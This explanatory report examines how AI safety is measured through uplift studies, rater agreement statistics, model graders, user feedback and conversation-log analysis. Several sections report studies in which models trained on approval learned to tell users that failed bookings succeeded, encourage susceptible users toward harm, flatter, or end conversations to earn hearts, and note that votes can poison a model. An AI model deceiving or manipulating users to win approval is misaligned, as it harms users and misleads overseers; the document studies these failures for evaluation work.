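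Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A simpler model in Sharma and colleagues' paper shows how much such models depend on their assumptions. In it, a project has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded AI model, each step has a 95% chance of success, so the project succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. With the guarded model, the researchers assumed that attackers have a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of getting a half-detailed one. A half-detailed answer lowers the step's chance of success to 50%. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%, and the project succeeds about twice in a million tries.

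On these averages, the filter reduces the chance of success about 36,000-fold. (The researchers' simulation gives a median of about 100,000.) The researchers assume that one mistake ruins the project, but concede that real people can often recover. If an attacker could notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, the guarded project would succeed 6.6% of the time and the unguarded one 88%. The filter would then reduce the chance of success only about 13-fold, even with the same red-team results.

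### Does the harmful text help anyone?

All these tests measure whether a person can get text out of a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that this isn't what matters most. Red-teaming usually stops when harmful content appears, without testing whether anyone could use it or could have found the same thing with a search engine. They propose measuring harmful-capability uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm compared with existing tools:

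uplift ratio = performance with the AI system ÷ performance without it

If novices score 20 out of 100 on a task with ordinary internet access and 50 when they also have an AI model, the ratio is 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a group in which the AI works alone, to show whether the people contributed anything. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use a safer task that needs similar skills and then show that results on it predict results on the dangerous one.

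Published uplift ratios vary widely. In the list that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled, they run from 0.94, in an exercise in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, to 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. Four of the nine entries give no sample size. The UK AI Security Institute reports a larger effect. Non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (presumably a 95% interval, 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, an uplift ratio of 2.7. Someone would also still have to carry out the protocol in a laboratory.

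If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning of the most serious kind, but it can easily happen by chance in a small study. One study on their list had eight people in each group. If 10% of people could do the task unaided, there would be a 43% chance that nobody in the group without AI succeeded.

Small studies can also miss a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers who find no significant uplift shouldn't report that there is none. They should set the largest uplift they would accept, then test whether the data rule out anything bigger. The same rule would improve reports of red-teaming. A developer could state in advance the highest success rate it would accept among skilled attackers, and keep testing until the results ruled out anything higher, instead of announcing that nobody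 broke a filter.

Uplift studies could test a safeguard more directly than a bounty does. Researchers could train a filter to block a harmless stand-in for weapons work, such as growing an innocuous microbe, and let red-teamers attack the filter. One group of novices would then get the answers the red-teamers obtained, a second would get unrestricted access to the model, and a third would get only the internet. Suppose the red-teamers obtained answers to six of ten questions. If the novices given those answers did no better than the internet group, the filter would have worked despite the leaks. If the six answers closed most of the gap between the internet group and the group with unrestricted access, a bounty in which nobody obtained all ten would offer a developer little reassurance.

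## How far can human judgements of harmful answers be trusted?

Every result so far depends on a person or software deciding which answers were harmful. In Anthropic's first bounty, red-teamers learned to collect points from the grading checklist by writing very long answers. People are the usual check on software graders, but people also make mistakes and disagree with each other.

### From a written policy to a verdict

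A developer usually starts with a written policy on what the model should and shouldn't do. Someone turns this into a rubric, a scoring guide that breaks the policy into specific questions. Several raters then apply the rubric independently, ideally without knowing which model wrote the answer, and a rule settles their disagreements. If the raters are consistent enough, the developer can give the same rubric to a model grader, check the grader's verdicts against the raters', and use the grader on the thousands of answers that people don't have time to read.

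The mental-health company Spring Health built VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes its rubric, which has five headings, such as whether the chatbot notices signs of risk and whether it guides the user to human help. Under each heading, a rater chooses "best practice", "suboptimal" (for faults unlikely to hurt anyone directly) or "high potential for harm". If the user shows no sign of risk, the rater can mark the heading "not relevant". The worst fault decides the rating, so a warm, sensible reply that leaves out a crisis line when the user needs one gets "high potential for harm" for guidance.

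Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, producing 450 sets of three ratings. All three agreed in 336 sets and two agreed in 113, and the majority's choice became the consensus. In the remaining set, all three disagreed, so the psychologist's rating became the consensus.

Researchers can count an answer as harmful when most raters flag it, or when even one does. Suppose an answer contains an insult that only a third of people would recognise. With three randomly chosen raters, at least one will flag it 70% of the time, but a majority will do so only 26% of the time. But acting on a single flag produces more false alarms. If each rater independently flags 5% of harmless answers by mistake, about 14% of harmless answers will get at least one flag, while a majority will flag under 1%. As with a filter's threshold, the choice of rule is a trade-off between missing harmful answers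 and flagging harmless ones.

### Three measures of one update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the work. Some wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies or gave general advice instead of rating answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from the new and earlier models.

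OpenAI reported three measures of the change. For psychosis and mania, they were:

| Measure | Older model | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated grading** | GPT-5, August 2025 version | Over 1,000 difficult test conversations | Compliant answers rose from 27% to 92% |
| **Production traffic** | GPT-5, August 2025 version | Difficult real conversations | Non-compliant answers fell by an estimated 65% |
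| **Clinicians' ratings** | GPT-4o | 677 answers in difficult conversations | Undesired answers fell by 39% |

On the automated measure, non-compliant answers fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. An average of this and the other two reductions, 65% and 39%, wouldn't describe any real change, because the measures used different conversations and the clinicians compared the new model with a different predecessor.

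The automated test started from a low score partly because of how OpenAI chose the cases. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), they were cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A later model would probably score higher on such cases even if it were no better overall. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test don't represent ordinary traffic. The addendum defines the score as the share of answers without disallowed content, while the announcement calls it compliance with desired behaviour, which sounds like a higher standard.

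The production figure is closest to what users experienced, but it depends on finding a few relevant conversations among millions. OpenAI also doesn't say who or what judged those answers.

The clinicians must have been measuring something different from the automated graders. If both had judged the same conversations by the same standard, the new model's 8% would be 39% below GPT-4o's rate, which would put GPT-4o at about 13%. The August version of GPT-5, at 73%, would then have been more than five times as bad as the older GPT-4o, which is hard to believe.

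The measures also differ on where the update helped most. In the automated tests, non-compliant answers about suicide and self-harm fell by 61%, the smallest drop of the three areas, while clinicians reported their largest drop there, 52%. This might be because the update was compared with different earlier models, and the August model already did fairly well on the suicide test.

OpenAI's summary gives a reduction of 65–80%, the range of the production estimates. The clinicians' range was 39–52%. OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind the clinicians' percentages, so a 39% reduction could mean that undesired answers fell from 50% to 30.5%, or from 10% to 6.1%.

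A later announcement, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives less detail. It reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% on internal tests, again without giving a starting rate. Clinicians advised on the design of the new safeguards, but OpenAI did not publish any ratings of the answers by clinicians.

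### Agreement beyond chance

In the October 2025 review, clinicians reached the same verdict on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur even if they had guessed. Researchers allow for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, which applies to two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each called their usual share of answers "bad" but chose them at random. If both call half the answers bad, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If both call a fifth bad, it rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, because they will often agree that an answer is fine.

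Two clinicians who agree on 74 of 100 answers could therefore be in quite different positions:

| | Each calls 50 answers bad | Each calls 20 answers bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Both say bad** | 37 | 7 |
| **Both say acceptable** | 37 | 67 |
| **They disagree** | 26 | 26 |
| **Observed agreement** | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| **Chance agreement** | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| **Kappa** | 0.24 ÷ 0.50 = 0.48 | 0.06 ÷ 0.32 = 0.19 |

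In the first case, when one clinician calls an answer bad, the other agrees 37 times out of 50. In the second, the other agrees only 7 times out of 20. Raw agreement is identical in both cases, but the second is much more worrying for a developer who wants to find bad answers.

When harmful answers are rare, a nearly useless grader can still have high raw agreement with human labels. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight automated graders, OpenAI's moderation software agreed with the human labels on 92% of 1,040 answers, but its kappa was only 0.21. It missed 35 of the 48 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 45 others. A program that called every answer harmless would have agreed with the human labels 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

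### What 71–77% agreement can support

OpenAI calls its clinicians' reliability "fair" but gives neither kappa nor the share of answers they judged undesirable. Their agreement of 71–77% would mean a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54 if they judged half the answers undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they judged a fifth undesirable. The share may have been high because OpenAI chose difficult conversations, but readers can't check this.

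One clinician's verdict is weak evidence about a single answer, but the average over hundreds of answers can still be informative. Suppose each clinician makes a random mistake on 15% of answers, in either direction. Two such clinicians will agree about 74% of the time. If the old model's true rate of bad answers is 40% and the new one's is 20%, the clinicians will report about 43% and 29%. They would see a reduction of about a third when the true reduction was a half. Random mistakes of this kind hide part of an improvement, so OpenAI's result could be an underestimate.

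Mistakes that clinicians share are more dangerous. If most of them prefer a certain tone, and OpenAI trained the new model to use it, they may agree that the new answers are better even if patients would be no safer. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer, and that knowledge could also have influenced their judgements.

It is also harder to judge whether the sample was large enough without the underlying rates. If half of the 677 answers came from each model, a fall from 50% to 30.5% would be far too large to be due to chance, but a fall from 10% to 6.1% would be borderline. The other two areas also improved, by 52% and 42%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The ratings are reasonable evidence that clinicians preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4o's, but poor evidence of how much better the answers were, and they don't show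 what happened to users.

### When the wording changes the verdict

The same person can also judge a request differently when it is reworded. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed these ratings and found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

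Three pairs are too few to show how common this is, and some raters may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't. The participants were also rating requests rather than answers, and an answer might give them more information to judge by. But in another data set, where people rated chatbots' replies, one person saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

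These inconsistencies affect the overall results. The less consistent raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, however, because someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent but doesn't help distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

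Instructions can also leave it unclear what raters should judge. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people who rate AI-generated images, notes that tasks about "harm to others" usually don't specify who the others are. One rater may imagine a typical adult and another a frightened child, so even careful and consistent raters may be judging harm to different people.

Researchers who test attacks face a similar problem when they define success. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the grader decide what counted as harm.

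Graders often differ in what they judge, with some asking whether the model obeyed and others whether its answer could hurt someone. If a model replies to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, it has arguably obeyed, but nobody is likely to believe the story. Wan and colleagues' own rule depends on severity. For weapons or hacking, steps towards the goal count as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counts only if it is plausible.

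The choice of grader can reverse a comparison. The human labels showed little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3 under the same attack. One classifier gave a success rate more than twice as high for Llama 2 as for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation software gave the reverse. The cut-off for counting an attack as successful also affects the result. When a grader scored harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or more and 1.3% counting only 5s. The human labels came from one researcher, so they are a clear reference point but not definitive.

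Model graders do especially badly on answers that attackers have found by searching. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several graders with people's labels on 6,642 answers and found them, on average, only slightly better than guessing. The test was hard because the researchers kept only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. But attackers' software selects answers in much the same way. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten apparent successes. Developers therefore need people to check the apparent successes, even if the grader did well on ordinary answers.

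### Clinicians and model graders compared

The VERA-MH results are more encouraging. Bentley and colleagues measured the clinicians' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters, and found an alpha of 0.77. Any two clinicians agreed about 83% of the time, which isn't far above OpenAI's 71–77%. But because they had four ratings to choose from, they would have agreed by chance only about 28% of the time.

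When GPT-4o graded the same conversations with the same rubric, its alpha with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. This doesn't show that it is a better judge than a clinician, because a consensus of three people contains fewer individual mistakes than one person's ratings and is therefore easier to agree with. Adding the model to the group as another rater is a fairer test. Alpha was then 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone, which suggests that the model's ratings agreed with the clinicians' about as well as another clinician's would have.

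The average doesn't show how often the model graders underrated the most serious failures. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases. The best of the four model graders found 90 of them and the worst found 82, so the graders gave between 15% and 23% of these cases a milder rating or "not relevant". A developer who relied on such a grader would have to expect similar errors. Running the grader again would help little, because each model gave nearly the same ratings every time.

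The clinicians' agreement may not carry over to other settings either. All six worked for Spring Health, which built the test, and they received training and then feedback after every 30 conversations. In their most common and most serious kind of disagreement (63 of 229), one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". This can happen because one missing item, such as a direct question about suicidal thoughts, is enough to move a conversation from the best rating to the worst.

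Another group of experts agreed far less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 single replies from four AI models on eight scales from 1 to 5. The psychiatrists had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute training session. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on psychosis, suicide and self-harm than about those on attention-deficit disorder.

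The lowest figure was for whether a reply made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They had understood the task but wanted different things from a chatbot, so the stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the more lenient one gave a 4.

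VERA-MH's rubric settles this dispute in advance. A chatbot that never mentions being an AI is rated "suboptimal" for that fault, whatever the clinician thinks. This rule, VERA-MH's more specific questions and its raters' shared employer probably all contribute to the difference between the two studies. With a fixed rubric, high agreement can show that people applied a rule in the same way without showing that the rule is good. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among human raters of replies to users with psychosis, but leaves using specialists as raters to future work.

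### Mistakes or real differences?

Raters may disagree because some make errors, which the developer should reduce with better instructions and more careful raters. They may also disagree because their values or experiences differ, which the developer needs to know and a single verdict hides. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), an early data set from Google researchers, contains evidence for both explanations. In the study, 123 people of different ages and ethnic groups in the United States judged 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each person answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and a "yes" to any of them meant that person judged the conversation unsafe.

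Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, but plenty of disagreement remained among the other 104. Safety experts at the company also differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The experts set the guidelines for such ratings, so the crowd may have missed real violations. The company's policy may also forbid things that most people don't mind. The researchers acknowledge more work is needed to separate sincere differences from mistakes.

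Later studies found that raters' backgrounds can change their judgements, though not always in the same direction. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside the targeted group rated content about Asians as less toxic than group members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated small panels that judged AI-generated images. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged bias in 24 to 28 images that panels of other raters had passed. A developer who relied on a panel of five similar people could miss the bias in all of those images.

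But a rater's background predicts individual ratings poorly. In Li and colleagues' data, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. The content of the prompts explained 27.3%, a larger share as expected, since the prompts ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous. Still, recruiting by age, sex and ethnicity alone will miss most of the differences between raters.

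*Who and What?* (2026) found that people's attitudes to a post consistently predicted how toxic they rated it, while demographic categories did not. This is partly to be expected, because one of these attitudes was whether the rater thought the post should be removed, which is nearly the same judgement as the toxicity rating.

Asking the same people twice can help a developer tell stable disagreements from random mistakes. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of answers and rate them again a month later. If each repeats 95% of their own verdicts, most of the disagreement reflects a stable difference between them, but if each repeats only 75%, random mistakes could explain all of it. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, such a test can't show whether a stable difference comes from values or from different readings of the question, so someone also has to ask the raters how they understood it.

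Mistakes and disagreements also need different remedies. If each rater independently misjudges 15% of answers, a majority of three will be wrong on only about 6%. But adding raters won't settle a dispute about what a chatbot ought to do, and averaging their ratings can produce a standard that no clinician holds. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, since it might only pressure experts into agreeing. They suggest that experts state their approach before they start rating, that researchers report the ratings by approach, and that developers treat strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour by the model.

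Some disputes are easier to handle when the developer separates the factual question from the policy question. The two psychiatrists could easily have agreed on whether a reply says that it comes from an AI. Whether every reply to a distressed user should say so is a policy decision for the developer, which can publish its policy for clinicians and patients to criticise.

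## What can user feedback and conversation logs reveal about safety?

Expert raters judge the answers that a developer chooses to show them, while users see all the others. Some users give explicit feedback by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, reporting an answer or complaining in public. Many more give implicit feedback through what they do next, such as rephrasing the question, correcting the model, leaving, or coming back the next day. The developer can also study the stored conversations, or logs, whether or not the user reacted.

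Suppose a biology filter blocks harmless questions from 16 students about yeast. One presses thumbs down, ten reword the question, and five give up and use a search engine. The thumbs-down data would include only one of these cases. A good analysis of the conversation logs could find all 16, as well as another student who got a wrong answer and believed it.

### Problems that planned tests missed

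User complaints exposed the flattery in the 2025 ChatGPT update that had passed OpenAI's checks. They also showed how attached some people had become to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it that August. Users protesting under the slogan "Keep4o" described the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some protesters had built their work around GPT-4o, while many had formed a bond with it and felt grief. Tests of GPT-5's answers could not have measured the effect of removing GPT-4o.

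Logs can reveal misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation, such as many accounts making the same request for a web page. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses AI models to summarise and group users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic staff used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines with the free version of Claude. They also found groups of conversations that the company's safety classifiers flagged too often or too rarely.

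Long conversations contain other problems that a test of single replies would miss. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found people who, over 50 to 100 exchanges, let Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. Each message might have seemed fine to a grader on its own. Some users who sent such messages came back to say they regretted it and that the words weren't really theirs.

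Implicit feedback is plentiful but harder to interpret. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who noticed ChatGPT's flattery stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. In usage figures, these people could look the same as satisfied users who now needed fewer messages.

### How informative are users' corrections?

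Researchers disagree about how much developers can learn from what users say after a bad answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 public conversations. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. But using the content of such feedback to train small models improved their performance only on short questions, not on longer, more complex ones.

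In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that automated grading had obscured the value of user feedback. They had one AI model plant errors in good answers and write a comment on each as if from a user. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became a command to delete every account. Other models then tried to improve the answers with and without the comments. With the comments, the share of errors fixed rose from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one.

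Success rates also rose with comments from real conversations, from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But when only the version written with the comment fixed the problem, a strong model grader preferred it in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

The planted errors are better evidence than the real conversations. In the real conversations, success meant addressing the user's comment, which is easier for a model that has seen it. The automated verdicts on success also agreed poorly with human labels in those conversations (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). Still, a developer who relies only on model graders will probably miss some faults that users have already pointed out.

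Some user corrections reflect personal needs rather than faults in the response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide which comments would apply to anyone asking the same question. It judged that 47.9% would, while the rest were specific to the user, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

### Why approval is a poor measure of safety

Users rarely rate a chatbot's answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a "Love" reaction, a heart users can attach. This small share would matter little if people gave hearts at random, because a hundred million messages would still yield 100,000 hearts.

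Users don't give feedback evenly across conversations. Heart reactions were concentrated in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot, and users often gave one as a way of saying goodbye. A programmer whose code finally works may close the window without leaving any feedback. A feedback button under every answer will also attract different people from one hidden in a menu. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) notes that no official standards exist for feedback tools, which makes it hard to compare approval rates between companies.

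The people who give feedback can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs or taking over their moral judgements and personal decisions. These signs became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who gives ratings had changed. If a model makes fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of rated conversations even if they are no more common overall.

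People may also approve of answers that harm them. In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe signs of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so some users may have liked another part of it. Liu and colleagues found that people often praised a model for answering requests it should have refused.

Some harm appears only after a user has rated the conversation. Users in Sharma and colleagues' data who had acted on Claude's words in ways that clashed with their own values often said they regretted it, and their approval was well below average. Approval was above average among users who had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still held it. Many other users will never return to the conversation to report what happened next.

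People outside a conversation can't rate it, even when it is about them. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorted beliefs most often concerned what somebody else thought or felt. If a chatbot assures a man that his sister is manipulating him, he can give the response a thumbs up, but his sister probably doesn't know the conversation took place.

Organised groups can also flood feedback channels. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 6,262 Keep4o posts, about 11% of those it could classify, as being about the campaign itself. The protesters may have been sincere, but the number of posts partly reflects how well they organised. Other users may be malicious, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user's votes can plant false claims in a model trained on user feedback.

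Several of these biases can combine to make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a week, and in 2,000 of them someone wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The old version usually advises them to see a doctor first. A new version usually agrees with them, and behaves as before with everyone else. One in 100 ordinary users leaves a rating, compared with one in 20 of those asking about their medicine:

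| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| **Thumbs up from ordinary users** | 784 of 980 | 784 of 980 |
| **Thumbs up from users asking about medicine** | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| **Overall approval** | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| **Users encouraged to stop their medicine** | 100 | 1,600 |

Approval rises by 4.6 percentage points, entirely because the chatbot now gives dangerous advice to 1,500 more people. Approval would still rise if everyone rated equally often. If only one in 100 of the people asking about medicine left a rating, it would go from 79.2% to 80.2%.

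### What happens when models learn from approval

The damage can be greater if a developer trains the model to earn good ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small model, Llama 3 8B, with other AI models playing the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

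In one setting, the model had to book trips with a tool that always failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs or theft, and learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model identified them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

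Such a model is hard to catch with general tests. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely changed, because those tests contain few cues that would trigger the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety training improved some of the scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead talked people out of their trips.

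These users were simulated, and the researchers designed the settings to reward such behaviour. In a follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three settings adapted from the earlier study, with half the users susceptible. They measured how much worse each model treated susceptible users than the rest. The relationship between model size and harm depended on the setting. Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting (correlation −0.84), but more when a general assistant gave advice on risky behaviour (0.81) or answered political questions (0.72).

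Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit cue for caution, such as being told they are a therapist, but are also better at detecting from tone that someone wants approval. When Eshuijs and colleagues added the therapist role to the advice setting, the link between size and harm disappeared. None of the seven safety benchmarks they checked reliably predicted the harm in all three settings. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so a developer can't assume that either pattern will hold for its own product.

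Han and colleagues tested a chatbot on real users at Meta. They trained one model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a third goal in training the chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety. Users randomly assigned to the version trained most strongly toward this goal gave 28% more hearts than users of the ordinary version. Hearts remained rare, rising from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,280.

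The training also lowered the chatbot's helpfulness score by 16% and worsened its safety score. People had often given hearts when saying goodbye, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes ended conversations that the user had not finished. The model that predicted hearts also gave proper refusals lower scores, because people rarely reward a refusal. A weaker version of the training produced 9.7% more hearts with a 4% loss of helpfulness, so developers can limit the damage by giving approval less weight.

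Other measures of popularity have similar problems. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences and found that a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Training too hard on predicted preferences can even lower engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a version of Meta's social chatbots that beat its predecessor in 70.7% of automated comparisons based on user traffic, an unusually high figure, while engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

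Training on preferences does not always make a model worse. Anthropic had trained a model to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and Sharma and colleagues had it choose the best of up to 32 replies. Its choices barely changed the share of replies that took over a user's judgement. Training on preferences also may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sycophancy in models before any such training, though another researcher did not find this in OpenAI's models.

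One possible remedy is to ask people for feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting it only after the evaluator has seen a simulation of the advice's consequences, and argues that this generally reduces the problem. A developer could do something similar by asking real users a week later whether the advice helped, although those harmed most might be the least likely to reply.

### Studying conversations without reading them all

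A log analysis should start from a random sample of all conversations, because those that users have rated or reported have the biases described above. For their main study, Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then used written definitions to rate the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe signs of each problem. When the researchers checked both models against human labels on a separate set, the small model had kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

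That approach works when researchers know what they are looking for. Clio, the system used to discover the spam, can also find things nobody has thought to look for. One model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. An analyst can then look through thousands of groups instead of millions of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

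Privacy is the main obstacle, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Clio has four layers of protection. The model that summarises conversations is told to omit private details. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. The model that describes the remaining groups is also told to omit private details, and a last model removes any description that still contains them. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups.

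These layers do not mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from such a system's output. Enforcing rules can also require staff to review individual accounts as well as summaries, so Anthropic restricts who may use Clio for enforcement.

Companies have usually decided for themselves what to study in their logs. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes a pilot in spring 2026 that let three outside groups choose their own questions. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations through a renamed version of Clio. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.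 In the Oxford team's early results, users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed and to feel more positive when it was warm, which is one more reason not to treat user approval as a measure of safety.

The outside teams could publish inconvenient results, but they never saw the conversations they were studying. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the teams received only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could therefore produce misleading categories without anyone noticing. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there failed on the Claude conversations. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described ways around its safeguards, which affected less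 than 5% of each study.

### When most of the alarms are false

As with false refusals, a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare, and this makes a detector's totals misleading. Suppose a million messages include 100 in which a chatbot encourages self-harm. A detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. Engineers describe such a detector with two figures:

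precision = real cases flagged ÷ all messages flagged = 90 ÷ 1,090 = 8.3%

recall = real cases flagged ÷ all real cases = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%

A developer who simply counted flags would report a prevalence of 0.109%, about 11 times the true figure of 0.01%. Counts can also be too low. The detector that Liu and colleagues used to find feedback in conversations had a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%, so it flagged only about 59 messages for every 100 that contained feedback.

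False alarms also hide change. Suppose a safety mitigation halves the real cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Real cases** | 100 | 50 |
| **Real cases flagged** | 90 | 45 |
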